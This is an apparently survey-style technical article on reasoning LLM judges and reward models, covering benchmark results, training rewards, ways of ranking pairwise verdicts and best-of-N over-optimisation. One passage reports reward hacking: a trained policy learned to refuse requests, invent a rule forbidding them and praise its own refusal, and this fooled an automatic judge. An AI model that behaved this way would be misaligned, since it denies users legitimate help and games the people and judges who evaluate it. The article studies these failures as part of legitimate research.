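The table compares the main version with the Llama models it started from. JudgeBench counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders.

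| Benchmark | Llama 8B | J1 8B | Llama 70B | J1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preferences | 56.4 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| PPE, correct answers | 54.7 | 59.2 | 65.7 | 72.9 |
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench | 32.3 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 60.0 |

The larger model improved a lot at recognising correct answers but hardly at all at predicting human preferences. A scalar model with 27 billion parameters scored 68.3 on human preferences, ahead of J1's 66.3. The training pairs may explain J1's weaker result. Their rejected responses are wrong or answer a different question, so the pairs contain little information about which of two acceptable answers people prefer.

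Reinforcement learning itself seems to have helped. At 70 billion parameters, J1 averaged 69.6 over the two PPE tests, while EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained on the same data with DPO, averaged 67.9.

Small differences between versions of J1 are less reliable. Adding a penalty for wrong verdicts lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on a test of 205 pairs from 48.3 to 42.0. In the standard form of GRPO, the rewards with and without the penalty are equivalent, so most of that difference is probably due to chance.

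### Reward Reasoning Models

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) used far more data, about 420,000 pairs. Of these, 80,000 came from Skywork's earlier preference dataset and another 80,000 from Tulu 3. GPT-4o labelled 80,000 more, and the remaining 180,000 or so each contained a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. The reward was +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The starting models, distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, could already reason at length.

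The researchers also trained control models, called DirectJudge, from the same starting models and data, but without written reasoning. These are the results on RewardBench:

| Category | 7B, direct | 7B, reasoning | 32B, direct | 32B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.0 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 94.7 |
| Harder chat | 69.7 | 70.4 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| Safety | 85.5 | 80.7 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Reasoning | 79.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 98.3 |
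| Overall | 80.2 | 82.2 | 90.4 | 91.2 |

Almost all of the benefit is in the reasoning category, which covers mathematics and code. There, a judge can work through a calculation in writing and find the mistake. It has less to work out when deciding which of two replies is friendlier or safer, and the direct judge did better in some of those categories.

Reasoning also helps more when the judge has to pick a correct answer from many. A scalar model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, beat the 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge on RewardBench, 94.3 to 91.2. But when choosing among 32 answers to questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, the scalar model picked a correct one 55.8% of the time, while the reasoning judge did so 77.4% of the time using a knockout tournament. The two had different starting models and training data, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

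### What more thinking adds

A judge that writes its reasoning can use more computation on a hard pair by judging it several times and taking a majority vote, or by writing longer reasoning.

Voting gives small gains. With 32 votes, J1's average on PPE rose from 59.8 to 61.3 for the small model and from 69.6 to 70.4 for the large one. With 16 votes, the scores in *Reward Reasoning Model* rose from 82.2 to 84.8 and from 91.2 to 91.9. Voting removes random errors, but not mistakes that the judge makes nearly every time.

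Longer reasoning can matter more, at least when the judge starts with very little reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained Qwen3-8B to reproduce the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, at three levels of reasoning effort. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the larger model, Qwen3-8B reached 79.9 with an average of 43 tokens of reasoning, 86.0 with 200 and 89.3 with 982. The second increase in length took nearly five times as much text and brought about half the improvement of the first.

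The judge in *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) first picks a few criteria and notes possible problems, then rereads the responses in light of these. Two passes worked better than one, but performance fell with three and fell again with four. Jiao and colleagues suspect that the judge starts to report errors that aren't there when it checks the same text repeatedly.

### Do more accurate judges train better policies?

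Raychev and colleagues tested this with creative writing. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter reference judge on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, treating the story with more votes as the preferred one. The judge agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then used it to label about 21,800 more pairs and trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on those pairs.

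They trained two kinds of judge at each size. One learned by imitation to output only a verdict. The other learned by reinforcement learning to reason first, and it agreed with the reference judge more often at every size. For the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the training method made a large difference:

| Training | Agreement with the reference judge |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| Imitating its own successful reasoning | 60.7% |
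| Imitating the reasoning of an ordinary 32B model | 64.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.2% |

The researchers then trained a policy with each judge. At every step, the policy wrote two new stories for a prompt, the judge chose one, and DPO updated the policy. The reference judge compared the resulting stories, and the researchers turned its verdicts into Elo ratings, which are Bradley–Terry scores on the scale used in chess.

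Training with the more accurate judge usually produced a worse policy. In seven of eight settings, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak score. Its average lead across all eight was 126 points, or about two wins in three comparisons on the usual Elo scale, but the lead was clearly larger than chance in only five settings. Accuracy was also a poor guide to when to stop training the judge. A reasoning judge saved at 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge at 82.3%.

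One explanation is that a judge learns from the stories in its training set, but the policy soon writes stories unlike any of them. The reference judge was also a verdict-only Qwen3 model, so it may have shared the verdict-only judges' preferences and favoured stories from policies trained with them. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the story from the verdict-only side in 42, close to an even split. Policies could also get high ratings without varied writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained by a verdict-only judge opened with the same line.

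Liu and colleagues found the opposite on general prompts, using gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge. Policies trained by judges without reasoning earned increasingly high rewards from those judges, but their scores from the reference judge fell. This is reward hacking, where a policy learns to raise its reward without improving its responses. The reference judge's scores kept rising for policies trained by reasoning judges.

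The policies had not become better assistants, however. One, built from Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to refuse the request, invent a rule forbidding it, and add a note praising the refusal. It did this in all of the more than 100 examples the researchers read. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which chose this policy's output over Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark.

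A difference in training may explain why the two studies got different results. Liu and colleagues' successful judges had first learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues skipped that stage and used only reinforcement learning, the reasoning judges led to reward hacking too. Raychev and colleagues couldn't have included this stage, because their reference judge wrote no reasoning. In both studies a language model decided which policy was better, so neither shows which kind of judge trains a policy that people would prefer.

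### Correct verdicts with wrong reasons

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a judge's reasons match those of human experts. They took preference pairs for which annotators had explained their choices and split each explanation into separate points. Each judge listed five reasons, and a language model matched each reason to at most one human point. Their score, rationale consistency, is the share of human points that the judge's reasons matched.

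In one example, a user asks for advertisements for a game called "Tips", each with at most 100 characters. Human annotators preferred response B, partly because response A left out the name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B, but o3 checked the lengths and noticed the missing name, matching three of the annotators' four reasons, while o3-mini praised B's emoji and its heading "Under 100 Characters" and matched none. Across the benchmark, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models tested found only about 40% of the annotators' reasons.

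Rewarding only the verdict let the judge earn nearly the same reward without checking the responses, and its reasons got worse over training. Rationale consistency fell from 25.1% to 21.1%, while the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%.

Wang and colleagues therefore multiplied the reward for the verdict by a score for the reasons:

reward = (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0) × average precision

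For each of the judge's reasons that matches a human point, average precision takes the share of reasons up to and including that one that match. It then adds these shares and divides by the number of human points. If there are four human points and the judge's first and third reasons match, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and the score is 1.67/4, or 0.42. If the first and second reasons matched instead, the score would be 0.50. The score is zero if the judge's verdict is wrong, whatever its reasons.

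| Model and reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict and reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict and reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

Rationale consistency rose to 37.2% on the same kind of data, but only from 23.9% to 25.3% on creative writing. A policy trained with the new judge scored 69.1% on a creative-writing benchmark, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the verdict-only version. On difficult general prompts, the gain from 19.1% to 21.2% was within the margin of error.

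The remedy needs explanations written by people, which are expensive. Because these explanations contain information that a bare label lacks, part of the improvement may come from richer training data. A judge can also list the right reasons without using them to reach its verdict. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the model's verdicts began to contradict what it had written.

### Training without human labels

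*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the labels with the judge's own verdicts. The judge assesses each pair eight times, scoring −1 when it chooses the first response and +1 when it chooses the second. The method averages the eight scores and adds the average of the labels it gave that pair earlier in training. The sign of the sum becomes the new label.

Suppose five of the eight verdicts favour the first response, for an average of −0.25, while the earlier labels were second, second and first, for an average of 0.33. The sum is 0.08, so the second response keeps the label even though most of the current verdicts favour the first. If the sum is zero, the pair is left out of training. A judgement that matches the label also gets a small bonus if its critique resembles the other critiques of the same pair.

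This method raised Qwen3-8B's average score on five benchmarks from 70.9 to 73.5. Reinforcement learning with human labels reached 72.5, and TTRL, which uses labels from the current vote alone, reached 71.7. Without the earlier labels, the score fell to 70.4, slightly below the untrained model.

In practice, Liang and colleagues still used human labels to remove pairs that the starting model judged correctly all eight times. Self-training also has a more fundamental limitation. It can make a judge more consistent, but a judge that consistently prefers the wrong response will label the pair wrongly and then train on its own mistake, with no way to detect it.

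### The cost of a verdict

A scalar model processes the text once and writes nothing, so it takes much less compute than a model that generates text one token at a time (*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, 2026). Jiao and colleagues timed several judges on the same two graphics processors and compared their average accuracy on three benchmarks.

| Judge | Type | Seconds per verdict | Accuracy |
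|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B | scalar | 0.25 | 78.8 |
| RM-R1, 32B | reasoning, one pass | 10.3 | 81.2 |
| Think Twice, 8B | reasoning, two passes | 9.5 | 82.6 |
| Think Twice, 14B | reasoning, two passes | 15.9 | 84.2 |

At these speeds, the 8-billion-parameter judge would take 19 minutes to compare all 120 pairs among 16 candidates one at a time. The much larger scalar model would score all 16 in about four seconds. Running many requests at once shortens the wait but doesn't remove the extra computation.

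The extra computation a reasoning judge needs, compared with a scalar model, varies with the setup. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu and colleagues, cites one reasoning judge that writes 900 to 1,100 tokens where a scalar model outputs one value. It also cites a comparison in which the generative model took only five times as long as the scalar model.

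Better data has also narrowed the gap in accuracy. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2's 8-billion-parameter scalar model scores 93.7 on RewardBench and 82.6 on RM-Bench. J1's 70-billion-parameter judge scored 93.3 and 82.7. The scalar model needed millions of cleaned pairs and J1 only 22,000, so a developer with little data has a stronger case for using written reasoning.

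Some researchers are trying to reduce the computation that written reasoning requires. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* combines a quick scalar judgement with slower written reasoning. Its two versions used 31% and 39% fewer tokens on RewardBench, but only about 6% fewer on the harder JudgeBench. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) compresses the written evaluation into a sequence of internal vectors.

### Reasoning about one response at a time

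Comparing pairs accounts for much of the time. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, training a policy with a pairwise reasoning judge took about six times as long as with one that scored each response alone. Scoring each response alone also prevents the judge from favouring a response because of its position.

A judge that scores each response separately can still learn from preference pairs. In a second version of J1, the model scores the two responses separately, and both judgements earn a reward if the preferred response gets the higher score. It is difficult to keep the standard the same across responses, because a judge that generates its criteria after reading each response may score one on accuracy and another on style.

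In *CE-RM*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) had the judge write its criteria from the prompt alone and then apply them to every response. They first tried this with Qwen3-Max, without training it. On RewardBench 2, the model scored 76.7 when it graded directly, 78.8 when it wrote new criteria for each response, and 79.8 when it used the same criteria for all responses to a prompt.

They then trained a 4-billion-parameter judge on about 5,700 pairs. For each prompt, the judge writes four sets of criteria and scores both responses twice under each set. Suppose that under one set the chosen response gets 8 and 6.5, and the rejected one gets 7 and 5. The chosen response wins three of the four possible comparisons, so the criteria get a reward of 0.75. The evaluation that gave 8 gets 1 because 8 beats both rejected scores, and the one that gave 6.5 gets 0.5 because 6.5 beats only one. The criteria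 and each evaluation therefore get separate rewards, even though the pairs are labeled only with which response is better.

Training Qwen3-8B with rewards from the judge raised its score on a creative-writing benchmark from 14.4 to 42.9. Using a similar judge that wrote new criteria for each response raised it to 37.6. Hu and colleagues had an automatic judge score the benchmark, so these results are open to the same doubts as those of the other policy experiments.

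Scoring each response separately produces ties, because the judge grades from 0 to 10 in half-point steps and good responses often get the same grade. Averaging four evaluations raised the judge's mean score over five benchmarks from 77.4 to 80.2 but took four times the compute. Even with averaging, it scored only 76.3 on RewardBench 2, where Skywork-Reward-V2's scalar model, which generates no text, scored 84.1.

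## Turning pairwise verdicts into a ranking

A scalar reward model's scores already form a ranking. A pairwise comparator, or a reasoning judge that reads two responses, gives verdicts only on pairs, so a developer who wants to order N candidates has to combine the verdicts. Any sensible procedure will find an order that fits all the verdicts if there is one, but when the verdicts conflict, the choice of procedure can change the ranking and even the winner.

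Suppose a comparator gives these verdicts on four candidates:

| Verdict | Probability | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| B beats C | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| C beats A | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| A, B and C each beat D | 0.9 | 2.20 |

The log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), put the verdicts on the same scale as Bradley–Terry scores. D is plainly the worst, but A, B and C form a cycle.

### Procedures that compare every pair

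The simplest procedure, which Jiang and colleagues call MaxWins, ranks responses by their number of wins. A, B and C each win twice and D never wins, so the top three tie. Counting gives C's narrow win over A the same weight as A's clear win over B.

MaxLogits, PairRanker's default procedure, uses the size of each win. It adds up the comparator's confidence over all of a candidate's opponents, with defeats counting as negative. If log odds measure the confidence, the totals are:

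- A: 1.39 − 0.41 + 2.20 = 3.18
- C: 0.41 − 0.85 + 2.20 = 1.76
- B: 0.85 − 1.39 + 2.20 = 1.66
- D: −6.59

The ranking is A, C, B, D. C finishes above B despite losing to it, because B lost so heavily to A.

Log odds grow quickly near certainty, so a few lopsided verdicts can determine the ranking. If the comparator were 99% sure that B beats D, instead of 90%, B's total would rise to 4.06 and B would come first, even though its verdicts against the other responses had not changed. Adding probabilities instead of log odds makes the ranking less sensitive to such verdicts, and A would still lead B by 2.10 to 1.89.

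A developer can also fit Bradley–Terry scores to the verdicts. With B fixed at zero, the best fit to the original probabilities gives A 0.36, C 0 and D −2.09. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the fitted scores make each candidate's predicted wins equal its observed wins, so they give the same order as total wins. B and C tie because the probabilities for each add up to 1.8. Fitting scores is useful when some pairs are missing, because it allows for the strength of the opponents each candidate faced. *Reward Reasoning Model* converts wins and losses into Elo ratings and notes that a sample of the pairs can replace the full set to save computation.

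The Kemeny rule picks the order that agrees most with the weighted verdicts. The order A, B, C, D has a total agreement of 4.6, the sum of 0.8 for A over B, 0.7 for B over C, 0.4 for A over C, and 2.7 for the three wins over D. The next best order is C, A, B, D, with 4.4. When the only cycle involves three responses, the rule amounts to ignoring the weakest verdict in that cycle, here C's win over A.

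With 8 candidates, a program can find the Kemeny order by checking all 40,320 possible orders. With 16, there are about 21 trillion orders, but the program can build up the answer from the best order of each subset of candidates, and there are only 65,536 subsets. In both cases, running the comparator will usually take far more computation than finding the order.

### Cheaper procedures

These procedures use a verdict on every pair, except for fitted scores, which can work from a sample of the pairs. Jiang and colleagues also tried a single pass, in which the program shuffles the candidates, compares each in turn with the current winner, and keeps whichever wins. In the example, each of A, B and C beats the winner between the other two, so the final winner is always the one of the three that comes last in the shuffled order.

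In a knockout tournament, the program pairs candidates at random and the losers drop out. Here, whichever candidate meets D in the first round wins the tournament. If A meets D, for example, B beats C in the other match and then loses to A in the final.

The two procedures need the same number of comparisons, but a knockout is more likely to pick the best candidate when comparisons have random errors. Suppose the best of 16 candidates wins each of its comparisons 80% of the time. In a knockout it needs four wins in a row, which happens 41% of the time. In a single pass it needs between 1 and 15 wins in a row, depending on when it enters, and its average chance is 24%. *Random Knockout Tournaments* (2016) makes a related conjecture that a balanced bracket gives the strongest player the best chance of winning and a format with one match per round gives the worst.

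| Procedure, for 16 candidates | Calls, one order | Calls, both orders | Successive rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 120 | 240 | 1 | full ranking |
| Merge sort | up to 49 | up to 98 | many | full ranking |
| Single pass | 15 | 30 | 15 | winner |
| Knockout | 15 | 30 | 4 | winner and rough tiers |

Calls within a round can run in parallel, so running time depends on the number of successive rounds. With enough hardware, comparing all pairs may finish sooner than a single pass, even though it needs eight times as many calls. Merge sort gives a full ranking with fewer calls than comparing all pairs, but if the verdicts contain cycles, the ranking depends on the starting order.

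Tournaments also have some theoretical support. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies a simplified setting where every response is either good or bad. It proves that if any method can learn to select a good response, then learning a comparator and running a tournament can too.

### Which procedures worked best

In tests of PairRanker, MaxLogits gave the best results. Jiang and colleagues describe it as much better than MaxWins, and they describe the single pass as very efficient when computation is limited.

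Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found a similar benefit from keeping confidences when combining verdicts on a single pair. Llama 3.1 8B judged each pair in both orders and could choose either response or a tie. Accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7% when the researchers took a verdict from each order and then combined the two, and 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities before taking a verdict. Two opposite verdicts cancel out, but the averaged probabilities still reflect which verdict had the higher probability.

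This advantage shrinks when the judge writes out its reasoning first, because by the end it has usually settled on one response. In the same study, the average spread of GPT-4o's probabilities on RewardBench and a second benchmark was 0.065 to 0.114 without written reasoning and 0.002 to 0.012 with it. When nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1, adding them up is almost the same as counting wins.

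A developer can recover some of the lost information by sampling several judgements of each pair and using the share of votes each answer receives. *Reward Reasoning Model* combined voting with a knockout among 32 answers. Using five votes per match instead of one required five times as many calls and raised the share of correct picks from 66.8% to 68.2% for the 7-billion-parameter judge and from 77.4% to 79.7% for the 32-billion-parameter judge.

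A pair needs more votes the closer its win probability is to one half. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) uses the distance from one half to measure how difficult a comparison is. A beats B with probability 0.8, so 7 independent votes give the right majority more than 95% of the time. C beats A with probability 0.6, so reaching about the same accuracy takes about 65 votes. Giving every pair the same number of votes is therefore wasteful.

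Knockouts can also improve scores, though not on every task. In *Knockout LLM Assessment*, Sandan, Dinh and Niehues (2025) had a judge score both responses in each match and averaged each response's scores over the tournament. Across three Llama judges and two kinds of task, the average correlation with human scores rose to 0.475, from 0.405 when the judge scored responses one at a time. All three judges improved on university exam answers. On translations, the 70-billion-parameter judge's correlation fell from 0.397 to 0.268. Sandan and colleagues suggest that a strong judge doesn't need other translations for comparison, and that seeing them only adds noise.

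*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) ranks 20 language models using verdicts averaged over many prompts. The usual method compares each model with one fixed baseline. Comparing all pairs of models and fitting Bradley–Terry scores raised the Kendall correlation with a human-voted leaderboard from 82.1% to 86.3%, after correcting for answer length. Since every pair had the same number of comparisons, ranking by average win rate would have given the same order, so the improvement came from using more opponents, not from the Bradley–Terry formula. A scheme that needs fewer comparisons, placing each new model by a kind of binary search, did almost as well. It may work less well for ranking single responses, because one wrong verdict can put a candidate in the wrong half of the ranking.

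### How often verdicts form cycles

Xu and colleagues also counted cycles on individual prompts. They took the answers of three models at a time, had a judge compare each pair in both orders, and averaged the results.

| The three models | Cycles, GPT-4-Turbo | Cycles, GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| All clearly different in strength | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Best clearly ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
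| Best two close, third clearly behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

Flipping a coin for every pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts were barely more consistent than chance. GPT-4-Turbo was much more consistent, but its cycle rate roughly doubled when all three models were close, as candidates from a single policy usually are.

Even a low rate of cycles produces many of them in a large set of candidates. Sixteen candidates form 560 groups of three, so rates of 4.0% and 8.5% would mean about 22 and 47 cycles per prompt. A developer who compares all pairs should expect cycles on most prompts, so the ranking procedure needs to handle them.

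*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 68% for Qwen2.5-Max, but for a different measure, the share of responses that belong to any loop of verdicts. It treats a pair as a tie if the verdict changed when the two responses were swapped. One odd verdict can have a large effect on this measure. If a judge orders 14 responses consistently, except that it prefers the last to the first, all 14 belong to a loop, although only 12 of the 364 groups of three are cycles.

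Yu and colleagues also trained a comparator, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, on Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts, and 64.3% of responses fell in loops. They then reordered the responses within each loop by number of wins and removed the verdicts that disagreed with the new order. Retraining on the remaining data, about 80% of the original, lowered the share of responses in loops to 50.5% but raised agreement with human judges by only 0.6 percentage points, so making a comparator more consistent evidently does little to make it more accurate.

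### Noise or real preferences

If cycles are random errors, a developer should remove them. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) takes this approach, treating verdicts in cycles as unreliable. Its guarantees assume that a true ranking exists and that most cycles come from random mistakes, though the paper acknowledges that responses with different strengths can produce genuine cycles.

Some evidence from Xu and colleagues supports the view that cycles are errors. The weaker judge produced more of them, and they were more common when verdicts depended heavily on the order of the responses. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, more than 96% of prompts had at least one verdict that changed with the order. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles on prompts where none of its verdicts changed. Asking for written reasoning made verdicts less dependent on order but produced more cycles, which would be surprising if order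 effects were the only cause.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested the noise explanation more directly. Seven open models repeatedly compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. If a model has one underlying order plus independent random noise, then whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The verdicts broke this rule more than noise could explain, even with the prompt wording and item order held fixed.

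One proposal is that a model has several consistent orders and uses one of them each time. If a judge picked one of the three orders from the opening section's example at random on each call, A would beat B, B would beat C and C would beat A, each two-thirds of the time. When Chawla and colleagues fitted a statistical model of this kind, the effective number of orders ranged from 1 to almost 5, and a single order was enough in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task.

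That doesn't make the cycles worth preserving. One of the highest figures, 4.86, was for OLMo 3 7B's comparisons of city populations, where only one order is correct, so the model's several orders must include systematic mistakes. More votes would remove random errors but not these, and could make a developer more confident in a wrong cycle.

When a cycle does reflect competing qualities, no ranking can represent it fully. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) reports that such cycles are common when judges weigh several objectives, and it looks for a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent instead of a ranking. In the worked example, every answer loses to another one most of the time, and even A, the safest choice, loses to C 60% of the time. But a policy that answers with A one-third of the time, B one-sixth and C half the time wins exactly half its comparisons against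 each of A, B and C. This is a reasonable goal for training a policy, though it doesn't help someone who has to show a user one answer.

The model in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, which learns the cyclic part of a preference separately, beat both a Bradley–Terry model and the general preference model on RewardBench 2. As with the general preference model's gains, the ability to represent cycles probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the benchmark mostly involves picking one correct answer out of four.

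### Building rewards from rankings

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each response, but a pairwise judge only compares responses. A common solution is to compare each response with one reference response and use the judge's probability as the reward. When the judge writes out its reasoning, that probability is usually close to 0 or 1 and carries little information about how good the response is.

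*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) bases the reward on a ranking. For each prompt, the policy writes eight responses and the judge compares all 28 pairs. In the full version, the judge votes eight times on each pair, and the program resolves cycles with an approximation to the Kemeny rule. The program first fixes the order of the pair with the most lopsided vote, then works down to the closest pairs, discarding any verdict that would complete a cycle. Each response then receives a reward of 0.1 for every response ranked below it.

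In the worked example, suppose the judge votes ten times on each pair and the votes match the probabilities. The program first places A, B and C above D, then A above B by 8 votes to 2, and B above C by 7 to 3. C's 6–4 win over A would complete a cycle, so the program discards it. GRPO's normalization then gives these scores:

| Response | Score from counting wins | Score after resolving the cycle |
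|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 | 1.34 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.58 | −0.45 |
| D | −1.73 | −1.34 |

Resolving the cycle makes training discourage C instead of encouraging it. Another response could have been in C's place if two votes had gone differently in each of the cycle's other comparisons.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that their rewards reflect how much better one response is than another. But once the responses are in a strict order, the rewards are always evenly spaced. Eight nearly identical responses get the same range of rewards as eight very different ones.

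Their second version largely avoids this problem. It compares each response with a fixed set of anchors, responses generated in advance by a reference policy, and counts how many anchors the response beats. Similar responses tend to beat the same anchors and so get similar rewards. The method also needs no rule for cycles, because it never compares the policy's responses with one another.

The table shows results for a policy built from Llama 3.1 8B and an 8-billion-parameter reward model:

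| Source of the reward | Training time | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 8.2 hours | 33.2% |
| Probability of beating one reference | 10.5 hours | 35.8% |
| Ranking from all pairs | 13.2 hours | 38.7% |
| Ranking from all pairs, 8 votes | 15.2 hours | 40.0% |
| Wins against 8 anchors | 10.6 hours | 39.4% |
| Wins against 8 anchors, 8 votes | 11.8 hours | 41.3% |

Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gains. With a 3-billion-parameter reward model, giving the probability method as many calls as the ranking methods raised its score to at most 32.8%, compared with 36.4% for rankings from all pairs and 35.8% for anchors. All these scores come from an automatic judge, so they don't show that people would prefer the resulting policies.

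Resolving cycles contributed little, adding 0.6 and 1.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 for the smaller and larger reward models, and 1.3 and 1.5 points on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge. AlpacaEval 2 has only 805 prompts, so chance alone could produce differences of one or two points. The lead of anchors over all pairs could also be due to chance.

For a group of n responses, anchors reduce the number of comparisons only when there are fewer than (n − 1)/2 anchors. With 64 responses per prompt, eight anchors would need 512 comparisons instead of the 2,016 for all pairs. With eight responses, eight anchors need 64 comparisons, more than twice the 28 for all pairs, although the reported training time was shorter with anchors.

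## Using the rankings to select answers and train models

A developer can use a preference model's ranking to choose which answer a user sees, or to train the policy to give better answers. The two uses require different strengths, and the preference model that best picks from 16 finished answers can be one of the worst to train against.

### What best-of-N gains

Cui and colleagues tested UltraRM, the scalar reward model they had trained on UltraFeedback, by using it to select answers from UltraLM-13B. They sampled 16 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, and GPT-4 compared the selected answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. UltraLM won 76.5% of these comparisons with one sample, 84.6% when UltraRM selected from two, and 91.5% when it selected from all 16. More than half of the gain came from adding the second sample.

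GPT-4 had also written the ratings that UltraRM learned from, so some of this gain may reflect GPT-4's own tastes.

The gains from adding samples would shrink even with a perfect preference model. Suppose the model always picks the best of N samples, and a judge compares its pick with one fresh sample from the same policy. Each of the N + 1 answers is equally likely to be the best, so the pick wins with probability N/(N + 1). That is 67% for N = 2, 94% for N = 16 and 98% for N = 64. Going from 16 samples to 64 quadruples the sampling compute and raises the win rate by about four percentage points.

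Measurements with a recent reward model follow the same curve. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, trained a model that draws many possible scores for a response instead of computing a single one, and ranked responses by the average. On five sets of questions with checkable answers, its average accuracy rose more slowly with each doubling of N:

| Candidates | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
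|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the chosen answer | 51.2% | 54.3% | 56.2% | 57.4% | 57.6% |

Some of the other reward models in the same test levelled off earlier, or chose worse answers at large N than at small N.

### Why more samples can make the choice worse

Best-of-N selects the answer with the highest score, which may be high because the answer is good or because the preference model's score is wrong. Drawing more samples makes both kinds of high-scoring answer more likely to appear, so accuracy can fall.

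Suppose a preference model ranks responses perfectly, except that one response in 1,000 contains a flaw, such as a convincing invented citation, that makes it worse than every other response but earns it the highest score. This model ranks two random responses correctly 99.8% of the time. The last column gives the chance that the response it chooses beats a fresh sample.

| N | Chance of choosing a flawed response | Win rate against a fresh sample |
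|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 80% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 93% |
| 32 | 3.2% | 94% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 92% |
| 256 | 23% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% |

Up to about 32 samples, the benefit of better candidates outweighs the effect of the preference model's flaw. Beyond that, the flaw has the larger effect, and with 1,000 samples the highest-ranked answer is usually worse than one picked at random. This is over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, and here it happens without any training.

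Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, derive a general limit on the damage. Let ε be the probability that the preference model and the true ranking disagree about two responses sampled from the policy. Compare best-of-N with any better policy that the developer would like to match. The shortfall in win rate is at most, leaving out a constant,

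N × ε × log(1/ε) + E

The first term accounts for errors by the preference model. It grows with N because best-of-N can return a given response up to N times as often as the original policy generates it. The second term, E, accounts for good answers that the original policy rarely generates. It is the part of the better policy's probability that exceeds M times the original policy's, where M is N/log(1/ε), and it shrinks as N grows. The best N balances the two terms, so it is smaller when the preference model is less accurate.

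Sriraman and Block also prove that, in the worst case, no other method that only samples from the policy and reads the scores can do much better than best-of-N with a well-chosen N. Earlier theoretical work had found best-of-N inferior to more complicated methods, but it measured the average true reward instead of the win rate. The difference matters when errors are rare but serious, because a disastrous answer can greatly lower the average reward but counts as only one lost comparison in the win rate. The newer result therefore gives little assurance to a developer who worries about such answers.

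The same paper proposes a simple way to stop the decline. The program picks a response at random from the top-scoring 1/M of samples, instead of always returning the top-scored one. With 1,000 samples and M = 16, it picks from the 63 top-scoring responses. In the example above, it would return a flawed response about 1.6% of the time instead of 63%, and its win rate would be about 95%. That is only one percentage point higher than ordinary best-of-32, and it requires about 30 times as many samples. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain dominant wherever developers can accept the decline at large N.

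Both methods need tuning, but the preference model's scores can't guide it, because the top score in a sample never falls as the sample size N grows. The developer needs a separate check of the chosen answers, such as human judgements or questions with known answers.

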